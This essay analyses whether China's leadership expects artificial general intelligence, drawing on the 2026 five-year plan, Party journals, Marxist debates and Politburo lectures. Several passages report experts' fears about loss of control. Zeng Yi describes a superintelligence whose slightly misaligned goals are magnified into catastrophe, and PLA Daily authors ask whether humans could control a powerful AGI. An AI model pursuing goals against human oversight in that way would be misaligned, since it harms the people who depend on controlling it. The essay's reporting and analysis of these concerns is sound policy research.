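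The clause's place in the plan also suggests a modest priority. It appears in chapter 12, which is about supplying the digital economy with computing power, algorithms and data. The plan's list of frontier science projects is in chapter 8 and begins with AI. The goals in that entry are high-performance AI chips, dependable software, new model architectures, algorithms that can explain their results and make decisions, and research on safety. The entry does not mention general AI.

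However, they come close to it four items later, under brain science. After asking for research into how the brain works and for treatments for brain diseases, they tell scientists to build a "brain-inspired general intelligent system" (类脑通用智能系统). The verb is stronger than "explore", and the phrase omits the word "artificial". This is probably the line in the new plan that refers to strong AI, if any line does, since Li Meng had said that strong AI would need a breakthrough in brain science.

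But the line is too short to settle the matter. In the same box the planners ask for a "general-purpose" (通用) quantum computer, where the same adjective means that the machine can run any program. A brain-inspired system could therefore be "general" in handling many kinds of task without thinking as well as a person. The planners set no level of ability or separate date for it. The box also lists fusion experiments, a crewed or robotic research station on the Moon and a project to defend the Earth from asteroids. Including general intelligence among such projects shows that the state takes it seriously as science and is prepared to wait for it.

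### Does the wording now mean AGI?

The best case for reading the clause as a reference to AGI comes from Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, an essay for ChinaTalk. Qian accepts that in 2017 the phrase could safely be read as "general-purpose AI", but thinks this is no longer so in the 2026 plan, because the next sentence mentions general-purpose large models separately. If general AI meant models like those behind ChatGPT, the planners would have told officials to explore a path to such models and then to develop them alongside industry-specific ones.

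Johanna Costigan takes the opposite view of the translation. Writing in DigiChina's forum, she renders the phrase as "general-purpose AI", where "general" describes the tool's uses, and contrasts this with American definitions of AGI, which emphasise human-like intelligence. She also observes that the word "pathways" suggests a longer-term goal, which is hard to reconcile with her translation. General-purpose AI was already on millions of Chinese phones by March 2026, so there was no need to explore pathways to it. If the goal is years away, it must be more capable than the models of 2026.

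The Beijing city government's measures of May 2023 support Qian on this point. They supported large models but also included, as Johnson notes, "exploring new paths" to general AI (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied and brain-inspired systems. The national planners used almost the same wording and also mentioned embodied intelligence in the same sentence. They probably meant something similar: a kind of AI beyond the current one, which researchers might reach by several routes.

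This evidence doesn't show how far beyond current models they meant. "General AI" in the plan could mean a machine that matches people at every mental task, or a system much more flexible and reliable than those of 2026 that still falls well short of a capable adult. The plan separates general AI from large models, which rules out the weakest reading, the one the industry ministry used in its 2023 competition, but doesn't establish the strongest.

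Qian also argues that scientists who want AGI have influenced the plan's wording. She points out that its list of technologies closely follows how Chinese scientists describe the road to AGI. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University spoke in 2025 of swarms of agents producing collective intelligence, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued in 2024 that AGI would come from fusing general and specialist models. The resemblance is real, but both ideas have other sources. Swarm or crowd intelligence (群体智能) was already one of Pan Yunhe's five directions in 2016, and the industry ministry had paired general and industry-specific models in June 2025.

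Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and doesn't claim that the leadership expects AGI soon. She notes that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention general AI and that policymakers have many more immediate problems for AI to solve. Costigan, despite her different translation, reaches much the same conclusion from the premier's annual work report, delivered the same month, which doesn't mention AGI. She infers that the idea was important enough for a five-year plan but not pressing enough for a one-year plan. She considers this prudent, since ruling AGI out would be almost as extreme as insisting that it is imminent.

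"AGI-curious" describes the text well. The clause is the central government's clearest statement yet that general AI is a goal for researchers and that the state should support them. It also gives some support to the claim that AGI will arrive at some point, since planners don't usually look for ways to reach goals they think are impossible. It doesn't support the fourth claim.

### Was it the first mention?

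Trivium China's statement that no consequential national policy document had mentioned AGI before needs correcting, because the 2017 AI plan, a State Council document that shaped Chinese policy for years, contained the same Chinese phrase. Trivium could still be right if the phrase meant something weaker in 2017, as Qian believes. But whoever proposed the topic in 2017 may have meant AGI, and the planners of 2026 did not define the phrase either, so there is little reason to count the later use as a mention of AGI and leave out the earlier one.

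The plan did give the phrase more prominence. It moved from one research topic in a box in 2017 to the main text of a plan for the whole government in 2026, as something for the country to do. The 2026 plan also appears to be the first Five-Year Plan to use the phrase. Because the phrase had already appeared in 2017, this is a smaller change than a first appearance would have been.

### Adoption, the frontier, or both

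At an event in Washington in the spring of 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI had not done more to destabilise relations between the United States and China. He said that if he were Xi and heard what American labs were saying about transforming the economy, he would find even a narrow American lead "nearly intolerable". Rinehart, who reports the exchange in "Adoption Over AGI", answers that Chinese policymakers are racing instead to embed AI throughout their economy.

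Krejsa's question is a good test of the fourth claim. A leader who thought the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest could hardly be calm about coming second. Xi's apparent calm is some evidence that he doesn't believe this, although he might have judged that panicking would make things worse or that Chinese companies would catch up.

The three texts mostly support Rinehart's view, which he wrote in May 2025, before any of them existed. The plan's box on AI+ is full of practical tasks, such as using AI to help control power grids, forecast the output of wind and solar farms, breed crops, tutor pupils and support doctors in small clinics. The planners also want robots in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. According to Qian, Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, made a similar point in public, saying that spreading AI to everyone matters more for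 China than chasing the grand story of AGI.

But the plan supports "over" only in the sense that adoption ranks higher than frontier work, not that adoption replaces it. The plan covers basic theory and model architecture before applications, and chapter 8 lists AI first among the strategic technologies. Rinehart's claim that China is embedding AI "rather than competing for AGI breakthroughs" was too strong even in 2025, when Xi had just asked for breakthroughs in basic theory.

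Johnson argues instead that frontier research and diffusion, the spread of the technology through the economy, are "inseparable pillars" of one strategy, with diffusion bringing growth and political legitimacy and frontier research bringing control over the technology. The text of the plan supports a version of this, since the planners clearly think the two activities feed each other. In the sentence after the clause on general AI, they ask for valuable real-world uses to drive both the deployment of models and their improvement. In chapter 8, they tell researchers to let use push forward the work on key technologies.

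Johnson wrongly treats "frontier" and "AGI" as the same thing. A government can want the best models because they make better products, because it fears depending on foreigners, or because it enjoys the prestige. Any of these motives would explain the plan's passages on algorithms and chips without a belief in AGI. Johnson also describes AGI as part of a single "state-directed project", but Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues in DigiChina's forum that the state uses procurement, cheap electricity and subsidies to make its goals profitable for firms, rather than telling them which models to build. According to Ben Murphy of CSET, the plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes on state-funded projects. A government that had settled on AGI as its goal might give them less freedom.

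Qian describes how diffusion could lead to AGI even if nobody in government intended it. Many American labs expect to reach AGI through software, with AI writing the code and doing the research for its successors. The Chinese scientists and founders she discusses more often argue that intelligence needs contact with the physical world. A model would see, predict and act through a robot, then learn from the results. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that a model trained only on existing data can't do this, because the data contain only what people have already expressed. If he is right, every factory that installs intelligent machines also supplies experience that better AI can learn from, and the AI+ initiative would be a route to AGI as well as an industrial policy.

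Qian reports that state-backed labs interpret the AI+ initiative creatively to justify research aimed at AGI, for instance on agents or AI for science. This explains why the same policy can look like an AGI programme to a lab and an industrial upgrade to a ministry. Qian thinks the state probably supports robots because of the low birth rate and shrinking workforce. The box on AI+ fits this explanation, since the planners send robots to jobs that lack workers and don't mention learning from the physical world as a way to general intelligence. In a separate box on new industries, they do ask for robot training grounds and research into "physical AI", but the aim there is better robots.

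In 2026, Chinese companies released two strong models, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. The Wire China, which had run *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* the year before, published an article arguing that the releases had shocked people who thought Chinese labs weren't focused on the frontier. According to the article, analysts had wrongly taken Beijing's focus on deployment as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled".

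This is a fair correction to careless writing about Chinese companies. A government's enthusiasm for AI in hospitals is very weak evidence of what a start-up's engineers are trying to build. Qian adds that companies may be working on self-improvement without using the term. MiniMax, a Shanghai company with a reputation for being purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported a system that discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days, and described the work in terms of AI+ adoption targets.

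But strong models are evidence about companies rather than about what the top leadership believes. The company that made Kimi K3 had customers and rivals, so the model would exist whether Xi expected AGI by 2030 or had never thought about it. The releases could change his mind about what Chinese firms can do, but they can't show what he had already concluded. Qian rightly warns against measuring China's determination to advance the frontier by the use of the word AGI in policy documents. Those documents are still better evidence than the models of what leaders expect, though.

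### What the planners assumed about 2030

The plan's economy-wide targets are a further clue, because planners had to make assumptions about the next five years to set them. They want urban unemployment to stay below 5.5%, compared with 5.2% in 2025. They also want output per worker to grow faster than the economy, as it did in 2025, when it grew by 6.1% and the economy by 5%. They expect the core digital industries to grow from 10.5% of the economy in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. They will keep gradually raising the retirement age and want to find more jobs that suit older people.

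These targets suggest that planners expect AI to contribute solidly to ordinary growth. Machines that matched people at all mental work before 2030 would invalidate nearly all of these targets. But the targets are cautious by design, and Chinese planners have been far too cautious before. In DigiChina's forum, Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University describes the country's clean-energy plans as underpromising and overdelivering. China added 315 gigawatts of solar power in 2025, almost six times as much as in 2021. A planner could suspect that AI will also exceed expectations and still set the 12.5% target.

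The planners are similarly practical about AI's dangers, naming data misuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information. They want a system for managing AI's risks throughout its life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as Xi asked for in April 2025.

The new plan is less optimistic about jobs than the 2017 plan, which predicted that AI would free workers for more creative tasks. It still asks officials to strengthen AI's job-creating effect, but it also requires the government to set up a mechanism for investigating and responding to AI's effects on employment, with help for companies to keep their staff and retraining for workers who have to change occupation.

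## Party journals, the Central Party School and official newspapers

The Party's press gives officials the reasoning behind the tasks set in plans and readouts. The Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi* (求是, "seeking truth"), comes out twice a month. The Central Party School publishes *Study Times* (学习时报) for the officials who train there. In the theory pages of *People's Daily*, professors and senior officials explain how policies follow from Marxism and Xi's ideas. If the leadership expected machines to match human beings, the Party's theorists would have to explain what becomes of the working class, and they would probably do it in these publications.

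Chinese officials can tell from the form of an article how seriously to take it. A speech by Xi is an instruction. An editorial (社论) in *People's Daily* gives the leadership's position. An article under a pen name usually comes from a team of writers, so it reflects more than one person's opinion. An article signed by a professor gives the professor's own views, and its publication shows only that the editors found them acceptable.

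A university reading list illustrates the ranking. Beijing Institute of Technology required its staff and students to read Xi's April 2025 remarks on AI and eleven other items. Ten of those concerned Xi's speeches, articles or activities, including his remarks while planting trees in Beijing. An article by the computer scientist Gao Wen on how to understand Xi's remarks about AI was optional.

### Writers who fear losing control

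Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, discussed superintelligence in an interview with Peng Fei, a *People's Daily* commentator. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in English that February. Zeng described AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence. He said superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and resemble a living thing. He thought it would become conscious and that people would probably not understand many of its thoughts and actions.

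Zeng mainly feared that if a superintelligence's goals differed slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference until the result was catastrophic. Developers currently teach models human values by having people rate the models' answers and training the models on the ratings. Zeng thought this method would probably fail with a superintelligence. The reason usually given is that people can't reliably rate answers they don't understand. He hoped that a superintelligence might develop empathy and altruism of its own, and he thought it better to slow down than to take the risk. He did not say when superintelligence might arrive.

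The interview shows that a commentator for the Party's main newspaper could treat superintelligence as a real possibility, but it is weaker evidence of policy. China Daily said the views were not necessarily its own. Its English-language readers are mostly foreigners, who had recently seen some prominent AI scientists support a temporary ban on superintelligence.

Military writers had already discussed machines beyond human control. Rong and Hu (2025) discussed how AGI would change war in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both work at the National Defense University, which trains the most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the military's first large-scale computer war-gaming system. Xi signed the order giving him a merit citation.

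Rong and Hu wrote that many people think that large models will only improve existing weapons and think that hopes for a military revolution will prove as exaggerated as earlier hopes for cyberweapons. Rong and Hu thought AGI was different because it would react faster and know more than any person, and would speed up scientific progress. The usual argument that AGI would be decisive also relies on faster scientific progress.

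Rong and Hu then warned that AGI would favour the attacker, so the best defence might be to strike first, which would make war more likely. If humans kept the decision to fire, they wrote, AGI would be a much weaker deterrent, but if humans gave it up, machines would decide who lived and died. They also cited the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he knows of no case in which a lesser intelligence controlled a greater one, and asked whether people could control a powerful AGI. They left that question open, and ended by telling readers to study AGI and prepare for a surprise attack by an adversary using it.

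Neither author gave a date. Only Ye Chaoyang, who wrote the newspaper's afterword, commented on timing. He wrote that every time people think they have covered 90% of the way from weak AI to strong AI, they look back and find that they may barely have passed 10%.

The article's translator, writing on LessWrong, concluded that it seems wrong to assume nobody at the top of the Chinese system is thinking strategically about AGI. Few other sources cover the armed forces. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort, acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector. Rong and Hu's article shows that a man who helped train China's commanders took AGI seriously. But Xi's signature on a citation for Hu doesn't show that Xi shared his views or knew of them. The translator also found no visible follow-up to the article. Military writers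 spent 2025 and 2026 on practical matters such as deploying DeepSeek's models and buying equipment. If the article had reflected an instruction from above, other military writers would probably have taken up its theme.

The translator also points out that Rong and Hu give the Chinese phrase for general AI once and then switch to the English letters "AGI", which he takes as a sign that they mean human-level AI. The newspaper's introduction supports his reading, since it describes AGI as being on a par with human intelligence. The letters alone are weak evidence, though. Xu Fei, executive vice-president of Fuyao University of Science and Technology, writes as if AGI already existed in *通用人工智能对高等教育的影响*, an undated article about higher education on the Huanqiu website. He says AGI technology has developed rapidly since the start of the century. Rong and Hu themselves are inconsistent, first treating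 large models as forerunners of AGI and later calling them a representative form of it.

Writers closer to government have used the term just as calmly. Lü, Li and Chen (2024), in *从GPT迈向AGI*, accepted that AGI was coming and predicted that it would become the infrastructure of future society, with uses in every industry. One of the three works at a centre under the state planning agency and another at a centre under the defence-industry regulator. They worried about shortages of data and computing power and about who would be liable when something went wrong.

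### Control as human judgement

In DigiChina's forum on Xi's Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati refers to an essay published in *Qiushi* the day before the speech. She doesn't name it, but it is probably Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a tool of human beings"), which the journal's website dates to 15 July. Wen Ping is a pen name. The essay does not mention general AI or superintelligence.

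Wen Ping still makes large claims for AI, writing that it is changing faster, spreading more widely and having deeper effects than any earlier technological revolution, and that things once found only in science fiction are becoming real. Wen Ping also warns that people may stop judging for themselves and accept whatever an algorithm produces, and that their work may shrink to labelling data for machines. If AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, and the public can neither understand nor question its decisions, people become "data nodes". A badly designed system for ranking job applicants could cause these harms without being as capable as a person.

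The essay criticizes the belief that algorithms can and should dominate business, society and the design of institutions. Wen Ping traces this belief to Western thinking that measures everything by efficiency, and argues against it using Marx and the Chinese classics, including Confucius's saying that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that he should not be good for only one thing. The proposed remedies are more ordinary: laws on data and algorithms, ethics reviews from research to use, accountability for companies, and teaching the public how AI works. Wen Ping writes on behalf of ordinary people, but the Party has its own reasons to dislike this belief, because it claims the right to design institutions itself.

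Arcesati suggests that, if the essay is taken at face value, the Party is moving towards a wider idea of human control that includes people's judgement, agency and power. The essay's wording gives her some support. Wen Ping writes that the more powerful the technology becomes, the more promptly institutions must keep up, and Xi's sentence in Shanghai about loss of control had almost the same construction. Both also wanted AI to remain a tool. Xi's speechwriters and Wen Ping may have worked from the same material, although such constructions are common in Party prose. If they did, Xi's "human control" probably covered people gradually handing decisions over to software as well as machines that disobey. But Xi spoke of loss of control and Wen Ping did not, so the essay can't fully explain what Xi meant.

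Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, called for human control of AI in an interview with *China Economic Times* about the risks of AI agents, while doubting that current AI is anything like a person. China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that large models mainly use statistics to produce the most likely output and lack genuine perception.

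After the Shanghai speech, the overseas edition of *People's Daily* discussed Xi's questions to humanity. On 22 July, the academic Zhu Konglin explained the question about machines that begin to think (People's Daily, 2026). He said that today's models and agents had become "thinking machines" because they already write plans, make preliminary medical diagnoses and operate equipment, sometimes in ways people can't fully predict. This supports the view that Xi was asking about the AI of 2026. Zhu also considered machines that think as well as people or better, but his concern was how people would then keep their emotional warmth, moral judgement and creativity. He thought people feared that AI would replace them, and he wanted a firm rule that AI must always serve people and never dominate them.

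Two days later the same edition carried a commentary by its reporter Wang Meihua (2026), *如果AI代替我们来思考* ("If AI thinks for us"), on students who use chatbots to do their homework. Wang thought AI was good at summarising and recombining what people already knew but could not create something from nothing. The page gave readers more reason to worry about lazy students than about superintelligence.

### Labour, value and the machine

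Wen Ping's claim that AI is essentially "materialized labor" comes from Marx's labour theory of value, in which a product's value is the amount of labour that society needs to make it. A machine passes on the labour that went into building it but creates no new value. If a loom takes 1,000 hours of labour to build and weaves 10,000 metres of cloth before it wears out, it passes on 0.1 hours of value to each metre. A weaver who spends 0.4 hours on each metre adds that much value, so the cloth is worth 0.5 hours a metre, leaving the yarn aside. Once every factory owner has an AI that does the weaver's job at almost no cost, the value falls to about 0.1 hours a metre. The cloth is as useful as before, but the AI has not replaced the weaver as a source of value.

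The theory is politically important because it explains exploitation. The owner's profit comes from the part of the weaver's 0.4 hours that the owner doesn't pay for. If machines could create value, profit might come from the machines, and Marx's case against capitalism would fail. Academic Marxists in China have therefore written many defences of the theory against challenges based on AI. For instance, Cheng Meng (2026) rejects a "theory of knowledge value" in *On the Commodification of Labor Power*, arguing that its supporters confuse the growing importance of knowledge in production with a change in where value comes from.

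Some of these writers seem to rule out AGI altogether. Wang Shuixing, who teaches at Jiangxi Normal University's school of Marxism, wrote in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* (2021) that accepting that AI could completely replace human labour would mean denying the labour theory of value, and with it the foundations of Marxism. Yu Tianyu, a professor at Jilin University's school of Marxism, acknowledged in *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思* (2025) that AI increasingly looked capable of replacing workers across the board, but argued that it could not fundamentally replace people. Yu said that critics were wrong to treat AI as a subject of production, meaning a producer and not just an instrument. *自主劳动还是自动生产?* (2024) sums up this position by describing AI as an intelligent machine, not an intelligent person.

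But Marx's theory only explains where value comes from while people work, so it allows for a future in which they don't have to. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx imagined industry advancing until direct human labour was no longer the main source of wealth, and he thought production based on exchange value would then break down. A Marxist could therefore welcome full automation as the end of capitalism. Wang Shuixing himself comes close to this view, as he expects AI to take over society's "general labour" and leave people free to work for their own development. He also says that whether AI can surpass human intelligence depends on how one defines "human intelligence", which changes with technology.

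So the theory mostly changes the vocabulary. The table compares some claims that people who expect AGI often make with the nearest Marxist equivalents.

| Common claim about AGI | How Chinese Marxists put it |
|---|---|
| Machines will do most of the work | AI will replace society's "general labour" (Wang Shuixing) |
| The owners of AI will grow much richer than everyone else | Knowledge becomes social while capital stays private, which worsens inequality (Cheng) |
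| AI might come to rule people | The machine might turn into an alien force that dominates human beings (Wen Ping) |
| AI will have goals of its own | Most deny that a machine can be a subject |

Wang Yaqi (2026), of the school of Marxism at Shandong Second Medical University, asks in *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系* whether AI could surpass human intelligence and turn against humanity, and how far it might threaten human survival. Wang answers with Marx's account of machinery and proposes closer cooperation between people and machines. Yuan Wei (2021) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* that AI's benefits and risks both come from how people use it, which ultimately depends on how society organises production. Officials who took this view could conclude that socialism already protects China from the worst risks. Wen Ping, writing in a far more authoritative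 publication, instead calls for new laws.

The claim that a machine could have its own goals is harder to reconcile with Marxist doctrine, which holds that AI is always a product of human labour and an extension of human abilities. Zeng calls AGI a tool, which fits that doctrine, but he describes superintelligence as something like a living being. Superintelligence is therefore harder for a Marxist to discuss than human-level AI.

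Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan University, argued in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025) against the idea that narrow AI, general intelligence and superintelligence are stages in the steady improvement of a single tool. In his view, there are breaks along the way, as AI turns from a tool into an agent and a superintelligent agent becomes a knowing subject. The article appeared in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学), one of the country's leading academic journals.

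*Study Times* offers much less evidence on general AI. Its front page on 25 May 2026 carried Zhang (2026), *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang Donggang is Party secretary of Renmin University, a political post. He opens by saying generative AI is transforming productive forces and relations of production, Marxist terms that the State Council had used in its AI+ opinions. He discusses how China should build an independent body of social science, so his concern is closer to ideology than to jobs or AI escaping human control.

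### Opinion or instruction?

These authors disagree with one another. Zeng wants to slow down on superintelligence, while Lü and colleagues want to remove the obstacles to AGI. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?* (2026), published in a China Computer Federation magazine, argues that AGI based on language models should not be the main goal. It favours "bounded intelligence" that people can trust and use, with AGI in data centres developing alongside specialised AI. According to ChinaTalk, Gao Wen described AI as in transition from weak to strong in *People's Daily* in February 2025. If the leadership had told editors when to expect AGI or what to think of it, they would probably not have published all of these views. Editors of academic or computing magazines have more freedom than those of *Qiushi*, so this range of views is good evidence of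 what Chinese experts are allowed to say, but weaker evidence for the Party's own theorists.

Johnson writes that Party sources show a clear line leading to AGI, but he relies on plans, readouts, local programmes and company statements and cites no article from *Qiushi* or *Study Times*. This weakens his case, because a Party that had made AGI a central goal would need to tell its members what it meant for workers and for socialism. Wen Ping's essay on people and machines doesn't mention AGI. The leaders might still expect AGI but avoid discussing it so as not to alarm workers, whose jobs it could take.

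## The scientists who brief the leadership

Nobody outside the Party knows which articles on AI Xi Jinping reads, but he has attended two Politburo lectures on the subject, one by Gao Wen of Peking University in October 2018 and one by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025. Both men have said elsewhere that machines with general intelligence are possible. If they told the Politburo the same, the top leadership has heard it from its own experts. It is harder to establish whether the leaders believed it, or how freely the lecturers could speak.

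### How the Party prepares a lecture

In *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, Gore (2020) writes that a Politburo member can propose a study session topic from the area he oversees, or a central Party office can suggest one connected with current events. Gore presumes that the general secretary makes the final choice, and the Center for Strategic Translation, which translates Chinese political writing, states that he does. The Central Policy Research Office, the Party's internal think tank, oversees the content of the sessions, and the General Office, which manages the leaders' work, coordinates the arrangements.

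A ministry usually finds the speaker. According to Osamu Tanaka's summary of a 2007 report in the Chinese magazine *Xiaokang*, the ministry sets up a team, or several competing ones, and picks people to write and deliver the lecture. The writer and the lecturer can be different people. The General Office approves the choices, and the two Party offices settle the final text.

Lecturers have described how little of that text is their own. Wu, Jiang and Li (2011) interviewed several of them for *Where 'top student' has a new meaning*. Zhang Baijia, a Party historian who lectured in 2008, said the final draft came out of group discussions and largely did not reflect the speaker's personal opinion. Jia Kang, an economist, said he could not go beyond his approved notes. Zhou Dadi, an energy specialist, thought a lecturer could offer an opinion but had to present the competing views and tell the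 leaders which was mainstream. Zhang suspected that scientists had more freedom than lecturers on politics, so Gao and Zheng may have had more say than he did.

These accounts come from Hu Jintao's time. By Gore's count, scholars gave every lecture in Hu's first term, while Xi's first term included 35 speakers from outside academia, such as officials and executives. China Daily reported that the heads of the central bank and two financial regulators lectured on financial security in April 2017. Gore concludes that the sessions are becoming a venue for "policy signalling or political charade". But Xi's staff chose professors for both sessions on AI.

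A typical session has about 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of discussion and 10 of closing remarks by the general secretary. But the April 2025 readout has only one sentence on Zheng's lecture, saying that he explained the subject and made "work recommendations". Nearly all the rest reports Xi's remarks. The Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP Politburo Holds Its First Collective Study Session for 2020* (2020) notes that almost every paragraph in the official summaries of these sessions opens with "Xi Jinping emphasized" or "Xi Jinping pointed out".

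Readouts also leave out detail from Xi's own remarks. The readout of the January 2026 session mentions only "related risks", but the full text of his speech lists them, starting with technology out of control. If the drafters cut that much from the general secretary's speech, they could easily have left out anything a professor said about AGI.

The legislature has been more open. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018) translates into English a lecture on AI that Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision, gave to the legislature's Standing Committee. For the Politburo's lectures, outsiders have to rely on what the lecturers have said elsewhere.

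### Gao Wen and the transition to strong AI

Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has links to the military. On 24 February 2025, two months before the Politburo's second session on AI, he published a long article in *People's Daily*, translated in part as Gao, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. As evidence of a race to AGI, the believer in ChinaTalk's staged debate cites the article's descriptions of AI as a strategic commanding height in great-power competition and of the world as moving from weak to strong AI.

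The phrases come from different parts of the article. In the Chinese text, which the website Laoyaoba reposted, Gao calls AI a commanding height in a paragraph on national strength. He means AI in general, and he says the country that gets ahead will have more say in international affairs. The remark about strong AI comes later, in a survey of the field.

The believer missed a stronger sentence almost immediately after that remark. Looking to the "more distant future", Gao writes that strong AI will have disruptive effects on everything, and that "whoever achieves the breakthrough first will hold the dominant position in future development". This is the closest that either lecturer has come in public to the fourth claim, that AGI will arrive within years and decide the contest between the great powers. Gao accepts something like the second half of that claim. He says the transition has begun,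 but he puts its largest effects some way off and gives no date.

The article's form makes it hard to tell how firmly Gao holds this view. It appeared in a series on studying Xi's thought, with a subtitle about deeply understanding Xi's remarks on AI. Gao repeats Xi's 2018 descriptions of AI as a strategic handhold and a strategic resource. He also quotes Xi as saying that whoever grasps the opportunities of big data and AI will have found the pulse of the times. The sentence about strong AI has the same "whoever" construction, but Gao doesn't attribute it to Xi, so the idea is probably his own. Readers of *People's Daily* could still take it for another slogan about seizing opportunities.

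Gao wants Chinese-made AI chips, a national computing network, better mobile networks and AI in transport and medicine. These recommendations don't look like a plan to win a sudden contest. Some of them suit his laboratory, which is a partner of the chip designer Huawei and is subject to American trade restrictions. He also wants more government support for open-source models, so that developers around the world can build on them. Like Xi's support for openness in Shanghai, this is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that the first country to reach strong AI will dominate the rest.

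The dangers he lists are also modest: data security, biased algorithms, privacy and intellectual property. But according to ChinaTalk, he co-wrote a paper in 2021 on technical countermeasures to the security risks of AGI. He had thought about more serious dangers than the ones he described in the newspaper, and a Party newspaper may not carry everything an adviser believes or tells the leadership in private.

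### Zheng Nanning and Yu Xiaohui

Zheng is an engineer who specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition and has increasingly worked on robotics and industrial automation. He took his doctorate at Keio University in Japan, later ran Xi'an Jiaotong University and set up one of China's first undergraduate degrees in AI. According to ChinaTalk's analyst, a talk he gave in 2023 on machine behaviour and embodied intelligence covered perception and cooperation between people and machines.

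From at least 2016 until at least 2021, Zheng listed three great challenges for AI: getting machines to learn without teachers, to perceive and understand the world as people do, and to have self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. The analyst thinks large language models have arguably met the first, since they learn from huge quantities of unlabelled text. The third goes beyond many definitions of AGI, because a machine could do every job a person does without having emotions. Zheng evidently thinks human-like intelligence is a legitimate aim for research. He has also told scientists neither to believe the hype about AI nor to play down its advances.

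According to Qian, Zheng thinks that processing data is not enough for AGI. A machine would also have to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust when they change. In July 2025, three months after his lecture, Zheng told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that an AI system should start from a general objective, break it into tasks, carry them out and use the results to improve its behaviour. Qian calls the lecture the most direct example of how scientists interested in AGI gained influence with the top leadership.

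Helen Toner, writing in DigiChina's forum on the session, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the choice of Zheng. She infers that the Politburo had no special interest in large language models or in what might follow them, citing Concordia AI's description of him as an old-school machine-learning researcher from outside the areas that were then booming. Toner is more persuasive than Qian on why the Party chose him. A leader who expected language models to reach human level within a few years would probably want to hear from somebody who built them. Zheng's specialities match what Beijing already wanted from AI, which was robots, industrial upgrading and trained engineers. But Qian may be right about what the Politburo heard, since someone with Zheng's views would almost certainly mention machines that act in the physical world when explaining the future of AI.

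Yu Xiaohui, the lecturer in January 2026, spoke about future industries as a whole. The readout doesn't mention AI, so it isn't evidence of his views on AI, let alone AGI. The choice of Yu does show that the leaders sought advice on quantum computing, fusion and robots from an institute that studies industries and advises on policy.

### Intelligence that needs a body

Zheng is one of several prominent Chinese scientists who think general intelligence depends on embodiment, meaning that a machine must have a body, or something like one, to act on the world and learn from what happens. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered this research in China in the 1980s, objects to treating thought as separate from the body and its surroundings. According to Qian, Zhang expects three stages on the way to AGI, in which language models interact with people, then agents interact with the virtual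 world, and finally robots interact with the physical world. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory also puts physical interaction last.

Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks embodied AI is crucial for machines to understand the physical world. He also thinks large models will remain the foundation of later advances, including robots. Zhu Songchun wants general AI to have values of its own. He expects machines to acquire them by learning from human examples, which requires them to live, in some sense, among people.

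American laboratories expect faster progress. Qian cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that AI could do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has set 2028 as the target for AI that builds its own successor. Software can improve quickly because a program can run, fail and try again in seconds, and a company can make thousands of copies of it. A robot has to learn in real time, so if each attempt to pick up an object takes ten seconds, a million attempts take nearly 116 days. A thousand robots could make the same attempts in under three hours, but someone has to build, house and repair them.

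On this view, progress depends as much on factories as on chips. Qian says the Chinese loop of self-improvement is larger than the American one and "far slower to close". It should also be less sudden, since rivals would see the robots being installed and have time to respond. China already makes large numbers of machines, and some local governments pay for training grounds where hundreds of robots practise tasks. A leader who accepted the embodied view could therefore believe in AGI and feel no need for a crash programme.

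Even on the embodied view, AGI could arrive quickly. Researchers are building world models, AI systems that predict how the physical world will respond to an action. If these became accurate enough, a robot could do most of its practice in simulation, much faster than in the physical world. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-affiliated laboratory, predicted that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026. Qian's point about speed is mostly inferred from the method these scientists favour, because they rarely give dates.

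She also thinks the theory is convenient. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, so they have a motive to favour a route that depends less on chips and more on manufacturing. Officials already want robots for other reasons, so a scientist who says that AGI needs robots can ask them for money even if they don't believe in AGI.

### From the adviser's belief to the leader's

The advisers themselves do not agree about general AI.

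| Scientist | Known link to the top leadership | View of general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen | Lectured to the Politburo in 2018 | Large models are the main route for the foreseeable future; strong AI will bring dominance to whoever gets there first |
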